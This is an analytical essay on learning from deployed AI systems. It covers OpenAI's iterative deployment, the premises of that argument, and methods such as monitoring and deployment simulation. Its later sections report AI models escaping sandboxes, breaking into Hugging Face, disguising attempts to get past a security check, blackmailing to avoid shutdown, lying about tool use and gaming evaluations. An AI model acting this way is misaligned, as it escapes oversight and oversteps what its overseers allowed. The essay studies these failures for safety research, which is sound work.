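# Learning from Deployed AI Systems to Make Their Successors Safer

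## What the feedback loop is and where the idea came from

Learning from deployment is an approach to AI safety in which a developer releases a system, watches how it fails, and applies the lessons to the next system. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has a declared policy of "iterative deployment", releasing successive systems partly to learn from their use. Supporters think experience with each system can keep the risks of the next one manageable. Critics doubt that this will still work when a failure stays hidden, appears late, or causes irreparable damage.

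### How a language model is made and replaced

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which the developer adjusts by training. OpenAI (2023) divides the work into three parts. In pre-training, the model processes a huge amount of text and acquires its general abilities. In post-training, the developer shapes its conduct. People write examples of good answers, or compare two answers and mark the better one, and the developer trains the model further towards what they preferred. The third part is the safety systems around the finished model, such as rules on what customers may use it for.

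A developer can update a deployed model by repeating the post-training and replacing the old version with the new one under the same name. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) noted that the version of GPT-4o that ran ChatGPT had gone through five major updates by May 2025. From time to time, the developer also trains a wholly new model and retires its predecessor. Here, "successor" covers both cases. Conversations with users do not ordinarily alter a model's weights, so experience reaches the next model only if somebody collects it, works out what it means and trains on it.

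### The steps of the loop

The feedback loop has five steps: a failure occurs in deployment, someone notices it, someone finds the cause, the developer corrects it in a successor, and the developer checks that the correction holds when the successor is in use.

In an invented example, a travel agency uses a language model to handle bookings by chat. A customer in Leeds asks for a room on 3/4, meaning 3 April, and the model books 4 March. Nothing flags the error, because a room on 4 March is a valid booking. The agency learns of the problem weeks later, when a clerk notices that British customers cancel and rebook unusually often and sends forty of their conversations to the developer.

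The developer's engineers first suspect that the model read too much American text. They run the forty conversations through a version saved halfway through post-training, and that version asks which month the customer means. So the model could already handle British dates. Later training taught it to guess, because the people who compared answers had preferred brisk replies to ones that ended in a question, and more British text would not have fixed this.

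For the next model, the engineers add comparisons that favor asking the customer whenever a date can be read two ways. The new model passes their tests, and the agency deploys it and counts the errors again. Wrong dates fall from nine in every hundred ambiguous bookings to one. But the model now also asks about 25/4, which can only mean 25 April, and a few impatient customers give up. The next round begins with this smaller failure.

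Several things had to go right. If the customers had blamed their own typing, nobody would have noticed the problem, and if the engineers had stopped at their first guess, they would have fixed the wrong thing. It also helped that a wrong hotel night is cheap and easy to undo.

### Testing, staged release and patching

Developers do several other things that resemble the loop and often feed into it. One is testing before release. An evaluation here means a test under conditions the tester has chosen, so it can miss problems that arise in deployment under conditions nobody thought of. For example, testers who always write "3 April" in full will never see the booking error.

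Staged release means giving one system to ever larger groups of users and deciding after each stage whether to go on, wait or stop. If the agency had tried the model in a single branch first, fewer people would have ended up with the wrong room. Whether any later model turns out better is a separate question from whether to keep releasing this one.

Patching changes a running system without changing the model's weights. The agency could add a standing instruction to spell out the month and ask for confirmation, and have it working by the afternoon. This is sensible while the slower correction is under way, but a successor deployed without the instruction may well book 4 March again.

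### Internal, limited and public deployment

Deployment here means any real use of a model, including use inside the developer before public release. Fortune (2026) reported in September that agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) now do much of the troubleshooting for OpenAI's researchers, and several teams have stopped holding office hours for it as a result. More than half of the tasks that agents completed in four to eight hours still needed a person to step in at least once. Internal use can reveal such facts before customers use the model, but it can also cause harm before then.

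In a limited deployment, the developer gives access to a chosen group, such as business partners, outside researchers or the first customers in a private trial. In a public deployment, the model is available to anyone who signs up or, if the developer publishes the weights, to anyone with the hardware to run it.

How people access a model matters as much to the feedback loop as how many people use it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts release methods into six levels, from fully closed to fully open. Access through an API (application programming interface) falls in the middle. It lets other programs send text to a model on the developer's own machines and receive text back, so the developer can monitor use, limit it and cut off abusers. Solaiman pointed out that once people can download a model, its misuse becomes hard to track and users can more easily disable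 its safety controls. A limited release can also become public unintentionally. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, planned to offer hosted access before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after twelve days.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

The history of the idea at OpenAI starts with GPT-2, a language model that the company held back. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019) described the model, which had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. GPT-2 wrote unusually coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam, so it published only a much smaller version. Many researchers objected. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an open letter in The Gradient, agreed that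 the worry about misuse was correct but disputed the decision.

In May, OpenAI announced a staged release, "the gradual release of a family of models over time". Each stage was a larger model, whereas the term now usually means releasing a model to a larger audience at each stage. Anyone could download each size as it came out, while selected partners studied the larger ones in advance. In August, OpenAI released a version with 774 million parameters and reported what the partners had found. In a Cornell University study, 72 per cent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83 per cent for real ones from the *New York Times*. Automatic detectors recognised machine-written text with an accuracy in the low to middle 90s per cent, but OpenAI thought practical use might need 99.9 per cent or more. The company still planned to publish the full model but said that a partner's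 findings, or malicious use of the 774-million version, could change that plan.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November. Readers had rated the credibility of its text at 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the previous size, and OpenAI counted the small difference as a reason to go ahead. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that further training could make GPT-2 produce extremist propaganda, but the company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" in the real world. That was limited reassurance, because people were running the smaller versions on their own machines, where OpenAI could not observe them, and the company conceded that it could not be aware of every threat.

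With GPT-3, a much more capable model, OpenAI kept the weights and gave customers access through an API. The API opened in June 2020 as a private trial, and OpenAI reviewed each customer's application before it could go live (OpenAI, 2020). The company said it chose this approach partly for commercial reasons and partly for safety, because nobody can adjust access to a published model that turns out to have harmful uses. OpenAI (2024) later reported that it had worked with Microsoft to find and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without any contact with OpenAI.

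### What the first two years of access taught

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), by Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at the company, and seven colleagues, describes what they had seen through the API. They had prepared mainly for influence operations, which are organised attempts to sway opinion with misleading text. They caught hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3, but for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and the role-play of racist fantasies. They had not foreseen some of these uses and had underestimated how common others would be. They also found that standard academic tests often missed the risks they met in practice. For example, some tests used multiple-choice questions, although the risks came from text that a model writes freely.

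One of OpenAI's responses was a patch that capped the length of GPT-3's output, which made sense if long misleading articles were the danger. A pilot study then showed that the cap had little effect on violations of the rules, and the team came to suspect that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater risk. OpenAI also changed how it trained GPT-3's successors. It had first treated GPT-3 as a research object and had not filtered toxic material from its training text as strictly as it might have. For later models it put more work into removing such material, with the help of classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) that it had built to detect hate speech, violence and other content against its rules.

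In that second response, the loop runs from use to the training of a successor. Brundage and his colleagues believed their approach had reduced harm, but they published no counts of misuse before and after the change, so outsiders cannot verify the reduction.

### The 2025 statement and Brundage's objection

By February 2023, OpenAI was recommending "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration" as the best way to handle the difficulties of deployment. Two years later, its *How we think about safety and alignment* restated this policy as a principle and gave a new account of the company's past. OpenAI said it had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at all cognitive tasks, to arrive in a sudden leap, but now expected a continuous series of increasingly useful systems. It attributed its decision to withhold GPT-2, which it described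 as "outsized caution", to the older view and iterative deployment to the newer one.

Brundage, who had helped plan the GPT-2 release and had since left OpenAI, objected at once. He argued that the release was fully consistent with iterative deployment and had foreshadowed it (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He wrote that OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared lessons at each one, and that no part of the decision was based on the idea that AGI would come as a leap.

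Documents from the time support him on motive. In February 2019, OpenAI justified its choice by the danger of deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale, and did not mention a sudden arrival of AGI. A year before the 2025 statement, in its comment to the US government on open weights, the company had also presented GPT-2 and GPT-3 as one continuous story and credited iterative deployment with the benefits of both. But his account slightly oversimplifies the sequence of events. In February the company described an experiment in responsible disclosure. It announced the plan to proceed by stages in May, and MIT Technology Review described this as a revision of OpenAI's stance. GPT-2 also did not go through the whole loop, so "foreshadowed" seems about right. OpenAI mostly used what it learned from each size to decide about releasing the next, and the main lesson it carried over to GPT-3 was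 about how to give people access.

The dispute over 2019 matters because the two accounts lead to different advice for later systems. If the caution over GPT-2 was a mistake based on a theory since discarded, developers should be slower to hold a model back. Brundage feared that this would create a burden of proof under which "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before acting, and otherwise keep shipping. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, added that the fears about GPT-2 look silly only in hindsight, and that OpenAI went step by step to test them while it could still withhold the larger versions, though it could not recall those already published. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement, was more sceptical in 2024 remarks that Willison quoted. He wrote that it is very hard to tell when an imagined harm will arrive,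 how widespread it will be and how severe, and that this is a serious problem for anyone who uses such harms to justify policy in the present.

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, raised a different doubt with Nolan. Iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are small, and he was not convinced that OpenAI's changes would be small enough. OpenAI had allowed for some of this in its statement, where it called insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones. It also named situations in which it might limit a dangerous model to trusted users or a restricted environment.

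## The argument, premise by premise

Trager's doubt about the size of the steps between models concerns one part of a longer argument. OpenAI states some of its premises openly and leaves others unstated. Written out in full, the argument for learning from deployment has seven:

1. Use reveals failures that tests miss.
2. Serious failures show up often enough for someone to observe them.
3. Fixes remove the causes of failures, and not only the symptoms.
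4. The failures are survivable and correctable.
5. The lessons transfer to the successor.
6. The lessons arrive before the next large step in capability.
7. Developers and governments act on the lessons.

Conclusion: the risk from AI stays manageable as systems become more capable.

The travel agency's booking error met all of these conditions. The argument extends the same pattern to failures that matter much more.

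### What "manageable" could mean

In the most ambitious sense, a risk is manageable if each model is safer than the one before. In a second sense, it is manageable if the total chance of disaster over all future releases stays below some limit. In a third, it is manageable if people merely tolerate it, as they tolerate road deaths, whether or not it is falling.

An invented example shows how much these meanings differ. Suppose the first release has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and each later release has half the chance of the one before. The risk of each release falls, and the total risk is bounded, because the chances for the whole series add up to no more than 2 per cent. Now suppose the chance stays at 1 per cent for every release. A company might find 1 per cent tolerable at each decision, but the chance of at least one catastrophe in fifty releases is 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>,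 or about 40 per cent.

A developer that only counts failures could also think things are improving when total damage is rising. If failures halve from one model to the next, but the average damage per failure quadruples because people have put the new model in charge of more money and machinery, the total damage doubles.

OpenAI's 2025 statement lists risks ranging from harm to one person to "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". A falling trend may be good enough for everyday harms, but the total matters for irrecoverable ones because later improvement could not undo them.

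### The case for relying on the loop

OpenAI is confident because it has moved away from expecting AGI to arrive in a sudden leap. In what it calls a discontinuous world, developers learn little from earlier systems about the one that matters and can only rehearse for it. In a continuous world, they can make each system safer by studying the one before it, so, in OpenAI's words, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The company added that people had judged the release of ChatGPT according to which world they expected, some as a chance to learn and others as a setback.

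The AI researcher Matthew Barnett has made a similar argument about the loss of human control. He expects many AI systems to gradually take on more work and authority, with none of them being decisive. In that case, developers can release flawed models, see what goes wrong and correct the later ones. He compares this gradual change to the genetic enhancement of humans, in which each generation might be somewhat healthier and cleverer than the last, without any particular moment at which "the superhuman" arrived. Many people who fear losing control instead imagine a single system that improves itself so quickly that nobody can stop it. Any flaw in that system's aims would be permanent, so its developers would have to get it right at the first attempt.

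In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain more fully why the change should be slow. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products and getting people and organisations to adopt them. Methods may improve quickly, but adoption takes decades, and it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous.

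Self-driving cars are the main example of a feedback loop under these conditions. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, and engineers used the better data from those drives to improve the software again. AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself, went through a similar process in a few hours. The cars needed more than two decades because their developers could not safely make each round much larger than the last. If other dangerous uses of AI grow in this way, people will have time to gain experience before the stakes become very high.

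Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to misalignment. If a robot told to get paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and have it redesigned long before they trusted it with anything important. This works for flaws that appear while the stakes are low, such as the robot's theft, which anyone would notice. But a model that behaved well until it had enough power would pass the early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception an engineering problem, and point out that defenders can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to help detect it. That is a reason to expect progress, but the detection methods are still unproven.

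They also put less weight than OpenAI on correcting the model itself. A model that writes a persuasive email usually lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud, so they would place the main defences in email filters, secure browsers and checks on orders for dangerous biological materials. Their general strategy is resilience, which they define, following the scholars Marchant and Stevens, as a system's capacity to deal with harm. The strategy includes early-warning systems, duties to report incidents, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government.

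The premise that failures are survivable depends partly on how resilient their targets are. An attack that shuts down a hospital's computers may only disrupt care if staff have practised working on paper, but may kill patients if they have not. So governments can make the premise hold for more failures by preparing, even if nobody improves the models.

Silicon Prairies' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) makes the boldest recent version of the case. It responds to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It recommends that people expect and "even welcome" such incidents, and cites as a precedent the Morris worm of 1988, a student's program that spread out of control and reached some 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet. The accident alerted companies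 and governments, which then had time to prepare for deliberate attacks. But the worm was a useful warning because it did limited damage. The example shows that a first serious failure can be mild, but not how often that will happen.

### How Narayanan and Kapoor changed their position

In May 2025, a month after their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor summarized one of their follow-ups in *At a glance*, a list of their writings, as claiming that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. In a 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk, Narayanan still held that the effects of AI would take decades to unfold. However, he and Kapoor have become less confident about safety.

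*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) added the qualification that although slow adoption explains why jobs and productivity change slowly, it does not protect anyone from attackers, who can use a new capability without first reorganising a company. The paper did not predict a smooth transition by default, and it named schools, hospitals and power grids among the systems at real risk. It argued that limits on access to powerful models would gain a few months at most, because freely available models soon catch up. It called on governments to use that time to build resilience, but described their record on this so far as "underwhelming". The case therefore depends heavily on the last premise, that someone acts.

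They conceded more after the Hugging Face attack. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology in September 2026, they wrote that they had been "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions". They also acknowledged paying too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is developing and testing a model, and underestimating how quickly abilities could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity. This affects the core of the original argument, which relied on slow adoption to keep the stakes low during the early rounds of learning. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during an evaluation, before any customer had adopted them.

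Narayanan and Kapoor, however, think the incidents support their belief in continuity. The agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. This is evidence that some warnings arrive early, but weaker evidence that most do, because investigators are more likely to find agents that hide badly. Narayanan and Kapoor also noted a fierce public reaction. They left open whether it would change how companies behave, and called that a test of their framework's usefulness.

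### The form of the argument

A lesson helps only if every premise holds, so small gaps compound. If each of the seven premises holds for 90 per cent of serious failures, and the exceptions are unrelated, the loop corrects 0.9<sup>7</sup> of the failures, or about 48 per cent. To correct 90 per cent, each premise would have to hold about 98.5 per cent of the time.

The exceptions are probably related, though. A model that conceals a flaw may defeat observation, diagnosis and repair at once. The loop would correct 90 per cent if the exceptions to all seven premises were the same cases, but only 30 per cent if they never coincided. Overlap therefore increases the proportion corrected, but it also means that the loop cannot handle the remaining failures at any step.

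Developers usually get more than one attempt. If a failure keeps recurring and each round has a 48 per cent chance of correcting it, three rounds will correct it about 86 per cent of the time. This is a large part of why trial and error works so well in ordinary engineering, where people often misdiagnose a fault at first. But it requires that everyone survives each round and can try again. If a developer overlooks a failure, or a fix does not carry over to the next model, the developer can normally come back to the problem, but nobody can do so after a failure that ends human control. A long record of corrected failures is therefore only partial evidence for the conclusion, since it cannot include a failure of that kind.

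Unlike the other premises, the premise that use reveals what tests miss explains why a developer should release a system in order to learn. Narayanan and Kapoor, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, mention one good example. Sydney, an early version of the Bing chatbot, behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected people to talk to it for more than a few turns. If tests caught everything, the premise would be false and developers would have less reason to learn from the public, but the world would be safer.

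Disproving one of the premises would not show that disaster is likely, because something other than learning from deployment may still keep the risk manageable. OpenAI's statement describes several layers of protection, all of which would have to fail before an incident occurred. Trager welcomed the use of every available tool, and told Nolan that he found it strange for OpenAI to rely less on theory.

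### What gradual progress supports

Most of the case above depends on progress being gradual. Gradual progress helps most with transferring lessons, since a lesson from one model is more likely to hold for the next if the two are closely alike. It also makes failures more likely to be survivable, because the worst failure of a slightly more capable model will probably be only slightly worse than its predecessor's.

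Small steps between models do little to support the other premises. They do not make failures visible, ensure that a fix reaches the cause, or make companies or governments act. Social media spread gradually over many years, yet according to Narayanan and Kapoor, researchers still dispute how far its recommendation algorithms caused the harms that people blame on them, and regulators have been slow to act. After a transport accident, by contrast, it is fairly easy to trace the harm to a faulty product.

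Even for survival, the support is limited. A gradual change can still cross a threshold at a particular moment, as a slowly rising river does when it overflows. Barnett could answer that control over the world is spread among many people and systems, and does not depend on a single threshold. But people could also lose control gradually. Each transfer of authority to AI systems might be small and sensible while making the earlier ones harder to reverse. Then no single release would have to be perfect, but the series as a whole would still have to stop before correction becomes impossible. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, raises a related objection to Narayanan and Kapoor. The effects of AI may well arrive gradually at first, but that does not mean AI will keep resembling past technologies.

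Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for present systems, with suitable precautions. But in his reply to OpenAI, he counted GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, o1 and Deep Research as plausible cases of discontinuous progress within OpenAI's own products. He expects more important discontinuities, at which existing safety measures stop working. He thinks this is likely to happen just as failures become far more dangerous, because greater capability would be a key cause of both. The transfer and survival premises would then fail together, although gradual progress seemed to support both. He concludes that iterative deployment can be great only if developers also use it to work out when to stop.

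Trager's condition, that releases should be frequent and the changes small, is a sensible response to part of this, but it cannot solve the timing problem on its own. Suppose models improve steadily by 12 points a year on some ability scale, and developers need three months to turn a failure into a fix. With one release a year, the fix goes into a model that is 12 points stronger than the one that failed. With monthly releases, neighbouring models differ by only 1 point, but the fix still goes into a model released three months later, which is 3 points stronger. Weekly releases would not narrow that gap, because the delay now comes from finding and making the fix. If progress becomes twice as fast, the gap doubles to 6 points, even though progress is as smooth as before.

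The speed of progress is disputed. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Paul Christiano predicted much faster gains within a year or two, as AI systems automate AI research. Christiano co-invented the technique of training models on human preferences and was until recently head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough for people to notice when things start to go wrong and respond appropriately. If he is right, even continuous progress may leave too little time to learn.

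### Where to direct effort

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, agrees with supporters of the loop that it usually works well. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), he wrote that people in most technical fields try a design, see what goes wrong and repeat until it works. If this is enough to align AI, he reasoned, humanity probably survives. He concluded that the futures in which AI kills everyone are mostly ones in which this process fails, and that people who want to reduce that risk should mostly work on those cases.

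The two best-known reasons are a sudden jump in capability and a model that behaves well in order to deceive its overseers. Wentworth did not consider either among the most robust. He was more concerned with ordinary ways a problem can go unnoticed, such as training that rewards a model for looking good to the people who rate it, or a failure to ask the right question. In one of his examples, an AI system designs a cheap fusion generator that works as promised, and nobody thinks to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. These failures don't require a sudden jump in capability, so his worry also applies in OpenAI's continuous world.

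However, Wentworth's inference has a gap, because where the danger lies does not settle where work will do the most good. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the loop works, with a 2 per cent risk of disaster, and a 20 per cent chance that it fails, with a 40 per cent risk. The overall risk is 1.6 plus 8, or 9.6 per cent. Five-sixths of it comes from the cases where the loop fails, so Wentworth is right about where most of the danger lies. But suppose one research programme could remove half the risk where the loop works, and an equally expensive one could remove only a twentieth of the risk where it fails. The first would lower the overall risk by 0.8 percentage points and the second by 0.4. Technical fields mostly advance by trial and error, so there is some reason to expect slow progress without it.

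The division into worlds where the loop works and worlds where it fails is also too sharp, because many real problems fall somewhere in between. Feedback varies in speed and clarity, and a developer may get a thousand attempts at one problem and three at another. The booking error produced clear evidence within weeks, while a subtle effect on users' judgement might take years to notice and longer to prove.

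Researchers can also move a problem along this scale. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is partly an attempt to make hidden faults visible enough to work on by trial and error. Researchers can also create a small version of the problem by training a model with a concealed flaw. They then ask colleagues who do not know what the flaw is to look for it, and improve the search methods after each miss. This gives them many safe attempts at a problem that might allow only one in deployment, but a method that finds planted flaws in a weak model may still miss a flaw that arises by itself in a stronger one.

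## How developers turn failures into changes in the next model

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI found flaws that nobody had planted in a general-purpose model that could work on a single problem by itself for very long periods. The company had allowed limited, monitored use of the model internally. The model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, but it also did several things that its users had not asked for and that the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the case from the first failures to the model's return to use. The case is a good test of the first premise, that use reveals failures that tests miss.

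### What the tests had missed

Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but the new one often kept trying. In one case, OpenAI gave it a task from a public contest in training small language models and told it to post its results only in the company's internal chat. The contest's instructions were to post on a public website, and the model followed those instead. After about an hour, it found a way out of its closed environment and posted its results on the site. In another case, it tried to get other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. When a security check stopped it, it disguised its next attempt and told the user it was doing so to get past the check.

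Tests designed for shorter tasks can easily miss this. A ten-minute test cannot distinguish a model that would give up from one that would succeed after an hour. OpenAI's safeguards also judged actions one at a time, and a series of individually acceptable steps can lead to something nobody would have approved.

The case supports the premise, although the contest entry was part of an internal evaluation. OpenAI was measuring the model's capabilities when a safety failure turned up. Long, realistic work exposed the problem, and a test can include such work, but somebody would have had to think of that test in advance. OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

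Limited internal use was enough to reveal these failures, so the case supports careful early deployment more than wide deployment. Even with such limited use, the company could not fully undo the contest entry. It quickly closed the public post, but other contestants had already seen the model's method, and several later record entries built on it. That did no harm, but a leak of something dangerous would have been just as hard to undo.

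Tests sometimes find a failure before it occurs in real use. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, placed models from across the industry in fictional dilemmas and found that some would blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the problem also surfaced in an assessment Anthropic ran while training Claude 4. The premise behind learning from deployed systems is therefore most plausible as the claim that use adds something to testing, rather than the stronger claim that use is the main way to find serious failures.

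### From an incident to an evaluation

Developers collect far more material than people can read, so they use other models to sort it. For ChatGPT, OpenAI takes conversations from users who allow it to use their data, removes identifying details, and has a grading model check each answer for known kinds of misbehaviour. The company also tracks signs of misalignment during training. By November 2026 it was monitoring all internal deployments in which models use tools, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

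Once engineers recognise a kind of failure, they often build a test for it with fixed tasks and criteria, and run it on each new generation of models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists some of the categories used for GPT-6.2, including getting round restrictions, misleading users about obstacles, taking destructive or unauthorised actions, and carrying out unauthorised requests from other agents. For the long-running model, OpenAI built such tests from the incidents. It reported that improving the model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use, but gave no figures.

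A test built from a single incident can be too narrow. If the travel agency's engineers had tested only "3/4" in hotel bookings, the new model might have learned to ask about that date but still guessed at "5/6" for a flight. In an experiment described below, researchers got an improvement that carried over to other tests when they trained a model on several tests of a failure at once, but not when they trained it on just one.

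Fixed tests also become outdated because more capable models are better at spotting artificial details. A scenario that seemed realistic to one generation may be an obvious test to the next. Developers then have to revise the test, which makes it harder to compare models over time. OpenAI (2026) updated some of its alignment evaluations within three weeks of releasing GPT-6 Astra and had to publish new results for Astra on the updated versions.

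In one study, OpenAI looked at models that often reasoned about how someone was overseeing or scoring them, a habit researchers call metagaming. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in use, so the test was useful for ranking models even though it gave the wrong rate of misbehaviour.

### Retraining, safeguards and the return to use

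OpenAI paused access to the long-running model while it worked on corrections. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long sessions, and that training the model to remember them made it behave as intended for longer. Forgetting instructions is a plausible cause of some of the failures, but it doesn't obviously explain the attempt to get at private solutions, because the model knew about the security check and deliberately tried to get past it.

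The company also added a monitor that reads the whole session as it develops. If the model seems to be bypassing a restriction, the monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. The company gave users better ways to inspect what the model had done. These measures are patches because they don't change the model's weights.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and having the model work through them again. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before, and the company judged every one they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited internal access. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

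OpenAI did not publish how many situations it replayed, what share of the bad actions the safeguards caught before and after, or how often the safeguards interrupted harmless work. "Considerably more" could mean a rise from two in twenty to eight, or to nineteen. The replay was also inexact, because the model does not make the same choices every time and the company could not reconstruct each situation perfectly.

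Even with those figures, the replay would mainly measure the monitor. If the model attempts twenty bad actions and the monitor catches fifteen instead of five, users are safer, but the model behaves no better. Retraining that cut the attempts from twenty to four would be more useful for a successor, if the same training worked on it, because a monitor protects the next model's users only if somebody installs it there too. The published result does not separate improvements in the monitor from improvements in the model's behavior.

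The severity ratings are also hard to assess. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command to stop every program it had permission to stop on a machine. The command timed out, so nothing happened. The incident is minor if rated by its outcome, but an aviation investigator would probably still want to know why the model issued the command. OpenAI ran the model, chose the situations and rated the results, so the evidence that the whole correction worked comes only from OpenAI.

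After its agents broke into Hugging Face that July, the company replayed the recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents' escape, more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Engineers who build a monitor after an incident know what to look for, so the replay is better evidence that the system would catch a repeat than of how it would do on something new.

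### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The long-running model's failures were discovered only once it was in use. OpenAI has also developed a method called Deployment Simulation, which uses past conversations to look for failures before a new model is released. Suppose someone asked ChatGPT last month to look up a train fare. Researchers keep the conversation up to and including that request, delete the old model's answer and have the new model write one. A grading model then checks the new answer for misbehavior, such as claiming to have looked up the fare without searching. Researchers repeat this over many thousands of conversations to estimate how often the new model will misbehave after release.

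In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the method on four GPT-5 series models, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve harmful content or conduct towards users, such as hate, help with violent crime, or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine mostly concern honesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, though one records whether the model mentions being in an evaluation.

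The researchers publicly registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 Thinking so that they could not adjust them to fit the results. They filed the first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and filed their final forecasts on 20 April, the day before they looked at the real rates. For the earlier models, they applied the method in retrospect.

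In the best-known result, the simulation correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases (92 per cent), against 7 of 13 (54 per cent) for OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts that have caused trouble in the past. The 13 cases come from three successive releases, and four of them concern GPT-5.4. They cover only disallowed content and include only behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Across all 27 comparable cases, including those with smaller changes, the simulation was correct in 20 and the usual tests in 16.

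It makes sense to concentrate on large changes, since developers most need warning of those, but nobody knows before release which changes will be large. A developer therefore cannot tell whether a new forecast belongs to the group that was right 92 per cent of the time. The usual tests were also at a disadvantage, because three of their six errors concerned extremist content, where they had found no unsafe answers from either the old or the new model, and the researchers counted these ties as wrong predictions. That is fair if the aim is to detect a change, but missing a change is a different fault from predicting the wrong direction.

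### Is it better than assuming nothing will change?

A developer could also assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted the rate of misbehavior more accurately than this assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but Williams and colleagues found no overall advantage on their preregistered measure. The simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed a lot, but in only 3 of the other 9. Many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's, which makes assuming no change a strong forecast.

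That assumption can never warn of a change, however. The following rates, per 100,000 answers, show how much the simulation's value varied.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
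| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate, so the developer could have known in advance that the rate would more than triple. The forecast for invented facts was misleading, because it predicted a large improvement and the rate went up. None of the honesty failures count towards the 92 per cent, because OpenAI's usual tests did not cover them.

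Calculator hacking is when a model uses a web browser tool to do a sum but behaves as if it had searched for something. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an automated search through simulated answers would have found it before that model's release, even though nobody had listed it as something to look for. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited to one fairly common fault, because it was the only new kind of misalignment that the researchers knew of in ChatGPT during the period. For GPT-5.4, the simulation underestimated how often this behaviour occurred by a factor of 21.

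To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. A perfect simulation would have produced the same rates as real use. The rates often differed, and differences between the simulated and real environments explained most of the largest errors. Without these differences, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a typical error of 1.5-fold across all the forecasts and treats the larger errors mainly as an engineering problem. That seems reasonable, but only forecasts for later models can show whether engineering improvements work.

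The method bears on the first premise because, if it works, a developer can find some of a new model's failures before people use it. People have already supplied the necessary situations by using the old model, so the evidence still comes from deployment.

### Answers that the model does not treat as a test

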